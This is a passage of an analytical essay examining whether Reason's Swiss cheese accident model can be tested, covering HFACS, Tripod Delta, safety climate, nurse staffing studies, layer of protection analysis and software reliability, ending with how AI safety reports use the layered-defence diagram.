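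O'Connor also compared students with experts, as Hulme and colleagues had done in an earlier study of their three methods. Agreement with the experts was only weak to moderate in both studies. Such comparisons are useful for checking training. But the experts had read the same kind of summary as the students, and two psychologists who settle their differences by discussion can still miss the same things. To mark the answers right or wrong, researchers would need accidents whose causes they already knew, perhaps created by planting faults in a simulator.

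Reliable coding can make a mistaken theory look better. Ergai describes how Li and Harris looked for connections between the levels of HFACS in their 523 coded accidents. They found that poor decisions at the top were associated with poor supervision, poor supervision with bad preconditions, and bad preconditions with pilots' errors. Ergai describes similar results from a later study of civil accidents as support for Reason's model. But all the cases were accidents, and the coders knew how each had ended. An analyst who believes that bad supervision leads to violations will look harder for bad supervision after finding a violation. If two analysts share this belief, kappa will be high and the connection will appear in the data whether or not it exists.

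Ergai also reports a different objection, which Dekker made in 2001, that HFACS moves an operator's error further up the organisation without explaining why the operator made it. Two analysts may agree that the ward manager's "planned inappropriate operations" lay behind the overdose and still not know why the manager ran the shift a nurse short, or whether a full shift would have caught the wrong setting. If the ward's records showed that second checks were just as careless on fully staffed nights, the analysts would have agreed on the category but been wrong about the cause.

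## Measuring latent conditions before an accident

Suppose that in March an inspector scores the pump ward and every other ward in the region in the same way, for staffing, equipment and second checks, and seals the results. In April a patient on the pump ward dies. Unlike an accident report, the March scores were fixed before anyone knew about the death, and they also cover wards where nobody died.

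Such scores can provide evidence against the claim that more latent conditions make accidents more likely, even if every ward has some. Reason called for this kind of test in 1990, when he was already helping to build a tool that could provide it.

### How Tripod Delta works

In 1986, Royal Dutch/Shell started a research programme on preventing human error (Cambon, Guarnieri and Groeneweg, 2006, *Towards a new tool for measuring Safety Management Systems performance*). According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Shell first hired the Leiden psychologist Willem Wagenaar, who invited Reason to join, and Jop Groeneweg did the fieldwork for his 1992 doctoral thesis. One product of the programme was Tripod Delta, which Hudson (1994) describes in *Tripod Delta* as a checklist for safety "health checks". It is based on the idea that managers can control the conditions people work in, even though they can't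 control what a tired worker does.

The method sorts these conditions into eleven general failure types. The researchers compiled the list from brainstorming, audit reports and accident scenarios. On the pump ward the types might look like this:

| General failure type | Example on the pump ward |
|---|---|
| Design | Two pumps look alike but use different units |
| Hardware | The label has worn off |
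| Maintenance management | Nobody has the job of replacing labels |
| Housekeeping | Both models lie mixed up in one cupboard |
| Error-enforcing conditions | The nurse works tired and in poor light |
| Procedures | The instructions don't say which pump they are for |
| Training | The course never covers the difference |
| Communication | The hazard warning never reached the ward |
| Incompatible goals | Saving money competes with filling the vacant post |
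| Organisation | Nobody is responsible for choosing pumps |
| Defences | Nothing stops an overdose once the rate is wrong |

Groeneweg explains the method in *Hazard Analysis* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of safety at work. He concedes that two of the types don't quite belong, because maintenance management is a mixture of the others and defences matter only after something has gone wrong. In Reason's 2000 drawing, ten of the types are therefore outside the cheese, and the eleventh, defences, covers all the slices.

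Employees anonymously answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each type. The questions are about small, recent events that can be checked, such as whether the telephone directory was wrong in the last four weeks or whether a meeting turned out not to be taking place. A cancelled meeting is not dangerous, but many such answers suggest that people in the organisation don't keep each other informed. Anyone who reports working with an outdated procedure must name it, which makes the answer more reliable and tells managers what to fix.

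The questions come from a bank that held a few hundred when Groeneweg wrote and about 1,500 by 2006. Consecutive checklists share no questions, so managers can't improve the next score just by fixing items from the last checklist, such as the telephone directory. The developers also balanced the checklists for difficulty so that an organisation could compare its results from year to year.

Suppose a nurse answers yes or no to 16 of the 20 questions about communication, marks the other four "not applicable" or "don't know", and gives the desired answer to 12 of the 16. Her score is 75%. The analyst averages the scores of many employees and compares the result with those of similar organisations. In May 1995 figures from more than 250 organisations in Western Europe, an average of 50% put an organisation exactly in the middle, and 60% put it ahead of about 69% of the others. Two more desired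 answers out of twenty could therefore move an organisation up almost 20 percentiles.

Some of the desired answers in Groeneweg's sample list are surprising. The desired answer is "no" to whether the organisation has a suggestion box, and "yes" to whether parts of the workplace are too noisy for people to understand each other. Perhaps people who can talk to their managers don't need a box, and the answer about noise may be a misprint. A strange question could still be useful if organisations that gave the desired answer had fewer accidents. Without that evidence, a reader can only judge the questions by whether they sound sensible.

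The eleven percentiles together form a profile, and managers start with the lowest. Groeneweg compares two imaginary organisations. One has excellent equipment, tidy premises and all its safety devices in place, but poor procedures, conflicting goals and conditions that encourage mistakes. The other is average on everything. He writes that the average one is safer "according to the accident causation model", though a traditional audit might not show it. This is a bold prediction and a good test of the theory, since an inspector walking round would probably choose the tidy site. But he supports it with the theory itself, not with evidence of which kind of organisation has more accidents.

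Reason and his colleagues made similar tools for British Rail, called REVIEW, and for British Airways Engineering, called MESH.

### Evidence that the scores mean something

The published accounts of Tripod Delta explain how the developers built the questions, but evidence that sites' scores correlate with their later accidents is much harder to find. Groeneweg mentions "extensive validation tests" to check that each question indicated the right failure type, but gives no results. A question could pass such a test without predicting accidents. Cambon and colleagues, who include Groeneweg, chose Tripod Delta from 21 methods for use in French factories. They cite field studies to show that the eleven types are valid in every industry, but they too give no accident figures.

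The one accident figure that is easy to find comes from a consultancy, TÜV Rheinland. Its *Winning hearts and minds* reports 30% fewer accidents in six months after four drilling rigs in the Netherlands used Tripod Delta. The rigs were working for NAM, a gas company half owned by Shell. The page mentions no comparison rigs and no number of accidents, and both are needed to judge whether Tripod Delta caused the fall. If the rigs had 10 accidents in the first half-year and 7 in the second, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large more than one time in five. The real numbers may have been even lower. Four rigs with 100 workers each would log about 400,000 working hours in six months, and at a few injuries per million hours they would expect only one or two injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. Companies also tend to call in safety advisers after an unusually bad period,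 and accidents usually fall after such a period whatever the advisers do.

Injury counts can also fall because the way of counting has changed. In *Safety Management and Safety Culture*, Hudson, one of Tripod's developers, writes that the effect of safety management systems can be "inferred, but not proven" from the improvement in Shell's injury rate after 1985. In one company, a considerable part of the fall came from giving injured workers restricted duties instead of time off, which took their injuries out of the main statistic.

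The best published test of a Tripod questionnaire comes from Dutch hospitals. In *The ecometric properties of a measurement instrument for prospective risk analysis* (2014), van Schoten, Baines and colleagues, again including Groeneweg, adapted a shortened version covering five of the eleven types, with 15 statements for each. Of the 1,015 staff invited from 13 departments in two hospitals, 626 filled it in. Answers were consistent within each type, with reliability between 0.78 and 0.87 for individual staff, so people who agreed with one complaint about procedures tended to agree with the others.

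The questionnaire did less well at the level of whole departments. Only 3.7% to 8.5% of the variation in scores was between departments, and the rest was between people in the same department. For incompatible goals, individual staff scores ranged from about 1 to 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but department averages ranged only from 2.01 to 2.24. Van Schoten and colleagues concluded that hospitals could use the questionnaire to look for risks, but warned that it may not be sensitive enough to detect differences between departments.

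This is a serious problem for prediction, because either the 13 departments were alike and the scores could not help identify the one heading for an accident, or they differed and the questionnaire missed most of the difference. Asking more people would help, but by the usual formula a department would need about 100 respondents for a reliability of 0.8 on incompatible goals. The departments in the study had about 45 each, and many wards don't employ 100 people. The study also did not compare the scores with harm to patients, so it could not have shown whether they predict harm even if the questionnaire had been perfectly sensitive.

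The hospital researchers used five types because the other six don't transfer well to other industries. A trial protocol from intensive care, *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training*, describes those six as specific to the oil industry. That is hard to reconcile with the view of Cambon and colleagues that all eleven apply everywhere. In 1990 Reason required the indicators to correlate with accidents across many kinds of system, so a list that has to be rewritten for each industry would only partly meet his condition.

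In 2017 Groeneweg and others at the Dutch research organisation TNO published a new survey meant to be broader. van Kampen, van der Beek and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the statistical properties and underlying model structure of 15 safety constructs*, tested it in five high-risk organisations to check whether the questions formed the expected groups. They left comparing the results with organisations' actual outcomes as a long-term goal. They also mention that Groeneweg's book compares Tripod Delta with Tripod Beta, the sister method for investigating accidents. Agreement between the two would be only mildly encouraging, because Beta sorts the causes of accidents into the same types and its users know that an accident has happened.

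Thirty-one years after Shell's programme began, there was almost no public evidence that Tripod scores predict accidents. Shell may have better unpublished data. Perhaps nobody ran the test because it would have been awkward. Managers who pay for a profile want to act on it, and if they fix the worst problems, the sites with the worst scores may go on to have fewer accidents than the rest, making a successful tool look useless. Researchers could avoid this by withholding some of the profiles from managers for a year or two, but few companies would agree to leave known weaknesses uncorrected for a study.

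### Safety climate and injuries

There is far more evidence on safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how much safety matters where they work. A typical questionnaire asks whether managers act quickly on a reported hazard, or whether supervisors overlook short cuts when a job is late. Safety climate is vaguer than a wrong telephone directory, but it is a general indicator of an organisation's health, which is what Reason asked for, and many researchers have compared it with injuries.

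Van Kampen and colleagues summarise three reviews, published between 2006 and 2009, that pooled such studies. All three found that workplaces or workers with a better climate had fewer accidents, and described the link as small or modest. The most recent, *Workplace Safety* (Michael Christian and colleagues, 2009), reported a correlation of −0.14 when researchers used each worker's own view of the climate and −0.39 when they used a group's average view (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The group figure is more relevant because a latent condition is a feature of the workplace as a whole.

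Some of this link may run backwards. If a colleague loses a finger in a machine, people may well decide that their managers don't care about safety, and a survey taken the next month will find a poor climate and a recent injury. A single survey can't separate the two directions, because it covers only accidents that have already happened. Many studies have relied on a single survey. *Associations between safety and contingency measures and occupational accidents* (1994), for example, used a survey of 915 workers on Norwegian oil platforms in the spring of 1990. The sample was large and the response rate was 92%, but the workers came from eight platforms, so any comparison between organisations had only eight cases.

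Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, sorted the studies by which measurement came first. When researchers measured an organisation's climate and then counted later injuries, the correlation was −0.24. When they counted injuries first and measured the climate afterwards, it was −0.29. Injuries were therefore correlated with later climate at least as strongly as climate was with later injuries. The first figure may also partly reflect the effect of injuries on climate, because a workplace with many injuries last year will probably have many next year, and last year's injuries have already worsened its climate.

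With a correlation of −0.24, a poor climate score is only weak evidence that a workplace will have more injuries. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 workplaces with a worse than average climate will have more injuries than the typical workplace, compared with about 42 of every 100 with a better than average climate. The likelihood ratio is 58 divided by 42, or about 1.4, which is lower than the ratio of 2 in the earlier example of inspectors' scores. The questionnaires predict injuries less well than this in practice, because the reviewers adjusted the correlations upwards for measurement error, and a manager has to use the scores with their errors.

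Van Kampen and colleagues also quote Dov Zohar, the psychologist who introduced the idea of safety climate, who concluded in 2010 that it offers "robust prediction" of safety across industries and countries. "Robust" is fair if it means that studies keep finding the link. Unlike the Tripod papers, the climate studies could have found no effect, and they found a small one in the direction Reason expected. They are weaker as support for latent conditions in particular, because a poor climate may reflect understaffing and bad equipment, or a bullying foreman, or a dangerous trade in which people get hurt often and resent it.

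### The rarity of serious accidents

The safety climate studies count injuries, mostly cuts, sprains and broken bones. Reason's model is about disasters such as a mid-air collision or an explosion, which researchers seldom count because they are so rare.

Suppose inspectors divide sites into a half with few latent conditions and a half with many. Suppose also that having many doubles the rate of serious accidents, from one to two per 1,000 site-years (a site-year is one site operating for one year). With 1,000 site-years of data from each half, the half with few latent conditions would still have at least as many accidents as the other about two times in five, by chance.

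To do better, the researchers need more site-years. They usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with no more than a 5% risk of announcing one that is not there. For rare events, the number of site-years needed in each half is then roughly

7.85 × (sum of the two rates) ÷ (difference between the rates)²

With rates of 0.001 and 0.002 this is 7.85 × 0.003 ÷ 0.000001, or about 23,500. The whole study would need about 47,000 site-years and would end with around 24 accidents in the good half and 47 in the bad half. A company with 100 sites would have to wait 470 years. The same formula gives much shorter times for more common events:

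| Event | Rate in the good half, per 1,000 site-years | Site-years needed in each half | Time for a company with 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 1 | 23,500 | 470 years |
| Major leak or fire | 10 | 2,350 | 47 years |
| Minor injury | 1,000 | 24 | 6 months |

These are minimum figures, since sites also differ in size and in the danger of their work. An industry with 5,000 sites could in principle complete the study of serious accidents in under ten years, if every site used the same checklist and handed over its results. But a Tripod question covers only the last few weeks or months, so a score from one spring can't be expected to describe the same site nine years later. Inspectors would have to score all 5,000 sites repeatedly.

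A very large effect would be easier to detect. If having many latent conditions multiplied the rate of serious accidents by ten instead of two, about 1,000 site-years in each half would be enough. The lack of a proven link with disasters is therefore some evidence against a very large effect, at least in industries that keep good records, but almost no evidence against a doubling, which would still be well worth preventing.

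Researchers count minor injuries because they can finish such a study in six months. This works if minor injuries and disasters have the same causes. Dekker doubts that they do in very safe systems, and the oil industry also gives good reason for doubt. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were visiting the Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. The well blew out that evening and eleven people died. Handrails, gloves and boots had protected the crew from ordinary injuries, but could not prevent the cement at the bottom of the well from failing.

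The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) reports that lost-time injuries in American offshore work fell considerably over the past ten years. This gives little indication of whether another blowout has become less likely. Even among injuries to single workers, minor and serious ones may have different causes. Drilling Contractor (2026) reports that at some drilling companies, the danger of being caught between two objects accounts for a third to more than half of the potential for serious injury. If most minor injuries there are strains and cut fingers, a checklist that predicted the total number of injuries could still miss most of the danger of serious injury.

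The best substitutes are events that could lead to the disaster, such as the wrong settings that the second nurse catches before they cause an overdose. For a drilling rig, unexpected flows of gas into the well would be a better substitute than hand injuries. Counting wrong settings or gas flows does not show how often all the layers fail together, but a score that did not predict even these events would be unlikely to predict the accident.

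### Nurse staffing and patient deaths

Researchers don't need the substitute if the serious outcome is common, as death in hospital is. Short staffing, one of the latent conditions on the pump ward, can be counted, unlike "poor organisation". Linda Aiken and colleagues (2014), in *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries*, studied 422,730 patients who had common operations in 300 hospitals. They asked nurses how many patients they had looked after on their last shift, and took the deaths from hospital records. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with a 7% increase in the odds of dying within 30 days of admission.

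About 1.3% of the patients died, or roughly 5,500 people, whereas the imaginary company would need 470 years to collect about 70 accidents. The large number of deaths allowed the study to detect such a small effect. For a patient with average risk, moving from a hospital with six patients per nurse to one with eight would raise the chance of death from about 1.3% to 1.5%, or two more deaths per 1,000 patients. Nobody on a single ward would notice the increase, and no investigator could tell from one patient's notes whether that death was one of the two extra deaths.

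Hospitals with more nurses may also have better surgeons or newer equipment, so comparing hospitals at one point in time does not show that the nurses made the difference. The Australian state of Queensland provided a stronger test in 2016, when a new law limited the average workload on certain wards to four patients per nurse by day and seven at night. In *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality, readmissions, and length of stay* (2021), Matthew McHugh, Aiken and colleagues compared 27 hospitals covered by the law with 28 that were not. They used the records of 231,902 patients from before the change and 257,253 from two years later.

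In the hospitals covered by the law, the odds of death within 30 days fell by 11%. In the other hospitals they rose by 7%, which could have been chance. Across the hospitals under the law, a reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with about 7% lower odds of death, similar to the effect in Europe. The state did not choose the hospitals at random, so something else may have improved in them over the same two years. Still, the law removed a latent condition in some hospitals and not in others, and the researchers counted deaths, which, unlike injuries, cannot be reclassified as restricted duties.

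The result supports Reason's view that a budget decision made far from the bedside can raise the risk of death for years without anyone making an obvious mistake. It does not show how the extra deaths came about. Nurses may have skipped second checks, noticed a failing patient too late, or had no time to help people out of bed. Many of the patients who died were also very ill and suffered no accident in Reason's sense.

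If deaths had not fallen, a defender of the Swiss cheese model could still have blamed some other latent condition. But the result would have counted against the claim about nurses and given the state a good reason to spend the money on something else.

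## Calculations that give layers and holes a definite meaning

Chemical engineers have a method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), that uses slices and holes and gives each hole a number. The Queensland study used neither when it tested a claim about nurses. LOPA takes one hazard at a time, such as an overflowing petrol tank, and estimates how often it will end in an accident despite the safeguards. In 2001, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) published the book that set out the method.

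British fuel depots took up LOPA after a tank at Buncefield, north of London, overflowed in December 2005. About 300 tonnes of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded. A task group of companies and regulators then recommended LOPA as a more consistent way to decide how much protection such tanks needed.

### Which safeguards count as layers

People can count almost anything as a slice in Reason's drawing, but in LOPA a safeguard has to qualify as a layer. GE's *LOPA workflow*, a manual for risk-analysis software, lists the four requirements of the international standard IEC 61511:

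- The layer must be specific to the hazard. A wall round a petrol tank can keep spilled petrol out of the groundwater, but it can't stop a vapour cloud.
- It must be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the trouble. If a stuck gauge let the tank overfill, an alarm that relies on the same gauge doesn't count.
- It must be dependable. In an example from GE's *Safeguards and IPLs*, an alarm qualifies because it works at least 90% of the time.
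- It must be open to audit, so that people can test it and keep records of the results.

Under Britain's official guide, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a layer must also be complete, meaning that it can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A high-level alarm is therefore only one part of a layer, along with the operator who hears it and the valve the operator closes.

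These rules would shorten the list of defences on the pump ward. The label can't detect or stop anything, so it isn't a layer even when it is legible. The hourly round may not qualify either, because the wrong pump can empty the syringe before the nurse arrives. The second check could qualify if somebody tests how often it catches a wrong setting. The ward has three slices in the 2000 drawing and five in the 1990 one, but at most one layer in LOPA. People could still dispute this count, but they would be arguing over facts, such as how quickly the morphine stops a patient's breathing.

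Analysts don't always apply the rules fully. According to the conference paper *Auditing IPLs using safety critical functions manuals* (2014), they typically determine whether a layer is effective and independent, but often nobody considers how to audit it until someone has to.

### A hole as a probability

In LOPA a "hole" is a layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer fails to act when a hazard reaches it. This number covers both the lasting holes and the brief ones that Reason described. Suppose a relief valve, which opens to let out excess pressure, jams once in 50 years on average, and engineers test it once a year. A jam goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the valve is out of order 1% of the time. An operator who misses one alarm in a hundred has the same probability of failure, although each lapse lasts a minute and each jam lasts about half a year.

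To estimate how often an accident will happen, analysts multiply:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × …

The initiating event is whatever first releases the hazard, and each P is one layer's probability of failure on demand. The full formula in the British guide also includes the probabilities of other circumstances required for the accident, such as a spark and somebody nearby. Analysts then add the results for every initiating event that could lead to the same accident.

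Take a chemical reactor in which the pressure rises dangerously once a year. A control system should cut off the supply of ingredients, but fails 1 time in 10. An operator should then respond to a separate alarm, and also fails 1 time in 10. Finally, a relief valve should open, and fails 1 time in 100. (The figures for the control system and the valve are the ones in AIChE's book.) The accident frequency is

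1 a year × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 a year

or one accident in 10,000 years.

### One cause that disables every layer

The multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the liquid in the reactor sets solid in cold weather and blocks the narrow pipes that lead to the control system's sensor, the alarm's sensor and the relief valve. If all three pipes are blocked on 1% of the occasions when the pressure rises, the accident frequency becomes

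1 a year × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0101 a year

or about one accident in 99 years. Accidents are now a hundred times as frequent, though the control system fails only 10.9% of the time instead of 10%, and the valve 2% instead of 1%. Someone who tested each layer separately would see little cause for alarm. The blockages might go back to a manager who switched off the pipe heating to save money, which would be as clear a latent condition as any of Reason's.

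The calculation also shows which remedy would reduce accidents more. Heating the pipes so that they block half as often would nearly double the average interval between accidents, which is now 99 years. Adding a fourth layer that fails 1 time in 10 would raise the interval only to just under 100 years if cold weather blocks that layer's pipe too. If all the layers were independent, the fourth layer would make accidents ten times rarer.

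*Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent*, a 2008 conference paper, says real plants often have "almost" independent layers, which have separate parts but share compressed air, electricity or cooling water. Under the strictest rule in the British guide, an analyst may not count two layers separately if they share a component. The abstract of *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* calls this pessimistic, because a partly dependent layer still gives some protection, but adds that assuming independence may be too optimistic.

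A strict analyst might count only the reactor's relief valve and estimate one accident in 100 years. That estimate is almost exactly right if the pipes block on 1% of occasions. If they block on only 0.1%, the true rate is about one in 900 years, and the company might spend money on a problem it had mostly solved.

### What would refute each calculation

The claim that every accident has latent conditions behind it fits whatever happens at the reactor. The two calculations make different predictions:

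| | Independent layers | Pipes blocked on 1% of occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Average interval between accidents | 10,000 years | 99 years |
| Chance of an accident within ten years | 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected joint failures of all three layers in 1,000 simulated pressure rises | 0.1 | 10 |
| Days a year with all three pipes blocked | None | 3 or 4 |

An accident in the first ten years would be strong evidence against the first calculation, which gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance. Ten years without an accident would hardly count against the second calculation, which gave that outcome a 90% chance. At one pressure rise a year, it would take about 300 years without an accident to provide strong evidence against the second.

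The engineers can test the calculation without waiting for accidents. If they check the pipes every day for several winters and never find all three blocked, the figure of 1% is almost certainly too high. An inspector might also refute the assumption of independence by finding on the plant's drawings that two of the layers share a pipe.

Refuting a calculation does not refute the method, because after an accident an analyst can always add a common cause that nobody had thought of, much as an investigator can always find another latent condition. But the analyst has to give the new cause a frequency, and the revised calculation makes new predictions that can also fail.

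### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a layer has been through *n* trials without failing. If its true failure probability is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Any higher failure probability would make that chance smaller still, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure probability. For example, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the layer fails no more than 1 time in 100.

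The engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a joint failure to support the claim that all three of the reactor's layers fail together no more than once in 10,000 demands. Each trial would have to include a real or simulated rise in pressure, with every layer free to respond. At ten trials a day, the trials would take more than eight years.

Engineers could also test the layers separately. Clean records of 30, 30 and 300 trials would support failure probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. If the layers fail independently, these multiply to 1 in 10,000, and the engineers would have run 360 trials instead of 30,000. However, no number of separate tests can show whether the layers do fail independently.

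Refuting the claim takes far fewer trials. If the layers fail together only once in 10,000 demands, the chance of a joint failure in the first 100 trials is about 1%.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent of one another and representative of real demands. Many latent conditions are circumstances that convenient tests leave out. If the engineers run all their tests on mild weekday mornings, they will learn nothing about blocked pipes, even from thousands of successes. A hospital that tests its second check only with a full shift will learn little about the nights when the ward is a nurse short.

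### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

For some systems, one failure in 10,000 demands would be far too many. Critical systems in civil airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft may have many critical systems.

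The calculations also show that a record without failures proves little about future reliability. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

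Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Software engineers hoped to get around this with layers. Separate teams would write three versions of a program, and the system would use the majority output, so it would fail only if at least two versions failed on the same input. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence the chance could be anywhere from zero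 to about 1%.

Programs written by unconnected teams can still fail together, because some inputs are harder for everybody. Suppose that one input in ten is hard, and that each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the easy ones. Each program fails on 1% of all inputs, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 input in 10,000. Instead, both fail on 1 in 1,000 (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10). Understaffed nights could similarly make separate safeguards on a ward fail together.

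Experiments have found such joint failures. Butler and Finelli describe a famous experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson, later a critic of the Swiss cheese model, tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini conclude from this and similar experiments that writing several versions improves reliability, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently.

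Such experiments work only when failures are common enough to see. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they took this as proof of independence, they would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli argue that at these very low rates, an experiment can show that failures are not independent but can never show that they are.

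The problem is less severe for systems that act rarely, such as emergency shutdown systems, because engineers can put them through many years of demands in a short time. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that receives one input a month could meet the airliner standard after about 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Real tests of such systems usually take much longer. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

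In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had ever meant to set a fixed limit. They wrote that faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far more tests, but that engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the simulator and the program that checked the results.

One cautious response is to design a plant so that it doesn't need near-perfect software. Under the British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini described in 1993, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Around the same time, the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor as a whole had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, so under those guidelines software could not have met the requirement alone. According to their later article, by 2011 the protection system of a proposed British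 reactor of a newer design had to fail no more than once in a billion demands. Supporting that figure by testing would take about 3 billion trials without a failure.

### Where the numbers come from in practice

Most companies that use LOPA have far fewer than 30,000 trials to support their numbers. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses that British fuel storage companies had sent to the safety regulator after Buncefield. Many didn't show that their layers were independent, and the same level gauge or control computer often seemed to serve more than one layer. The companies usually assumed a failure probability of 1 in 10 for gauges and for operators who respond to alarms. They took this figure from examples in the standard without showing that it was right for their sites. Only one of the 15 analyses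 included a check of how much its conclusion would change if an input changed.

The estimated accident frequencies ranged from one in about 520 years to one in about 53 million years. This range excludes one entry, presumably a mistake, in which the safeguards make the accident 15 times as frequent. The estimates differed most for the initiating events, which one company put at about 12 a year and another at less than one in 4,000 years. The estimates for the layers varied less, with the chance of all of them failing ranging from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5.

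The sites had different fuels, deliveries and equipment, so some of this spread must reflect real differences between them. Nobody gave the same tank to several teams, so we can't tell how much of it came from the analysts. Two companies with identical tanks could probably get very different answers from the same formula.

But the reviewers could identify many of the mistakes because the analysts had written down their assumptions. For example, they could see that some companies had counted low staffing twice, which nobody could have spotted in a Swiss cheese diagram. These companies used it once to argue that nobody would be near the explosion and again to argue that few people would die in it.

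### Management, culture and staffing

Some of the management decisions that Reason wanted investigators to look for fit easily into LOPA. If managers save money by testing the relief valve every three years instead of every year, a jam will last 18 months on average instead of six. This raises the valve's probability of failure, and the share of time that its hole is open, from 1% to 3%.

"Poor safety culture" is much harder to include. A culture doesn't detect a hazard or close a valve, and nobody can run 300 trials on it. It also can't be independent of the other layers, because it affects the people who run all of them.

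The British guide handles management mainly through audits. Companies have to ask how each layer's performance could get worse, what they need to check and how often, and how they will know people are doing the checks properly. Management therefore has no number of its own, but it affects whether the other numbers are still true. This is sensible, but unless somebody does the audits and updates the calculated accident frequency, it will stay the same while the organisation deteriorates.

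One company in the review did give management a number. Company G (the reviewers removed the real names) was analysing two tanks of a liquid similar to petrol. It multiplied its accident frequency by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Chambers and colleagues report no data behind either number and recommend removing both, since companies should not claim credit for such measures in a LOPA. On the company's figures, removing them raises the accident frequency from one in about 520 years to one in about 52.

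The reviewers were probably right. Good training helps mainly because trained operators make fewer mistakes, and the company had already estimated how often its operators would make them. Its method could also only make the tanks look safer. A company with bad training would have had to multiply by more than 1, and few companies would choose to.

Some of the other companies used a more careful method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). The analyst starts with a typical error rate for the type of task and raises it for bad conditions. For example, a shortage of time can multiply the rate by up to 11, and the analyst judges how much of this full effect applies.

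Suppose the second nurse's check on the pump ward fails 2% of the time in good conditions. If the analyst thinks 40% of the full effect applies when the ward is a nurse short, the multiplier is 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5, and the check fails 10% of the time. An analyst who chose 20% would get 6%, and one who chose 80% would get 18%. The calculation now includes staffing, but the result depends heavily on one person's judgment.

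The hospital could test that judgment by having nurses check 100 practice pumps, with wrong settings and no patient attached, on nights when the ward is short-staffed. If they missed the error on about 18, the estimate of 6% would be clearly too low. The nurses would have to check the pumps during their normal work, without knowing which were the practice ones, or the test would not measure the effect of the time shortage.

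## Can a layered-defence argument for AI be checked?

A layered defence should be easier to test in AI than on a hospital ward. A company that runs an AI assistant can send it 100,000 practice requests and count how many get past the safeguards, while a hospital could probably slip only 100 practice pumps into its night shifts before the nurses noticed. Writers on AI safety often use the Swiss cheese diagram, mostly to argue that several imperfect safeguards together give good protection. Whether anyone can check this argument depends on how much the writers say about the safeguards.

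### The diagram in AI safety

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, recommends the Swiss cheese model to AI companies as a design principle. The layers it suggests include safety culture, red teaming (having people search a system for weaknesses), anomaly detection, information security and transparency.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an early version of a review that more than 30 countries now back, suggested "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence". The later *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) includes a Swiss cheese diagram. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, the 2026 edition has it too. The caption reads, in part, that current techniques "are all flawed, but layering them can offer much stronger protection", and it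 does not mention independence.

AI companies make the same argument about their own products. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that Google DeepMind appeals to "defence in depth", the engineers' term for using several layers, when it discusses misuse in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core principles. *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety*, a 2025 conference paper by Shamsujjoha and colleagues, proposes layers of guardrails for AI agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks over many steps. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) applies the Swiss cheese diagram to the software built around an AI system.

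Perneger's questions about the slices, the holes and the arrow work for these versions too:

| Version | Slice | Hole | Arrow | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | A safety measure, from safety culture to anomaly detection | A weakness in the measure | Not defined | An AI catastrophe |
| *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* | A line of defence | The failure of one line | Risks in general | Not defined |
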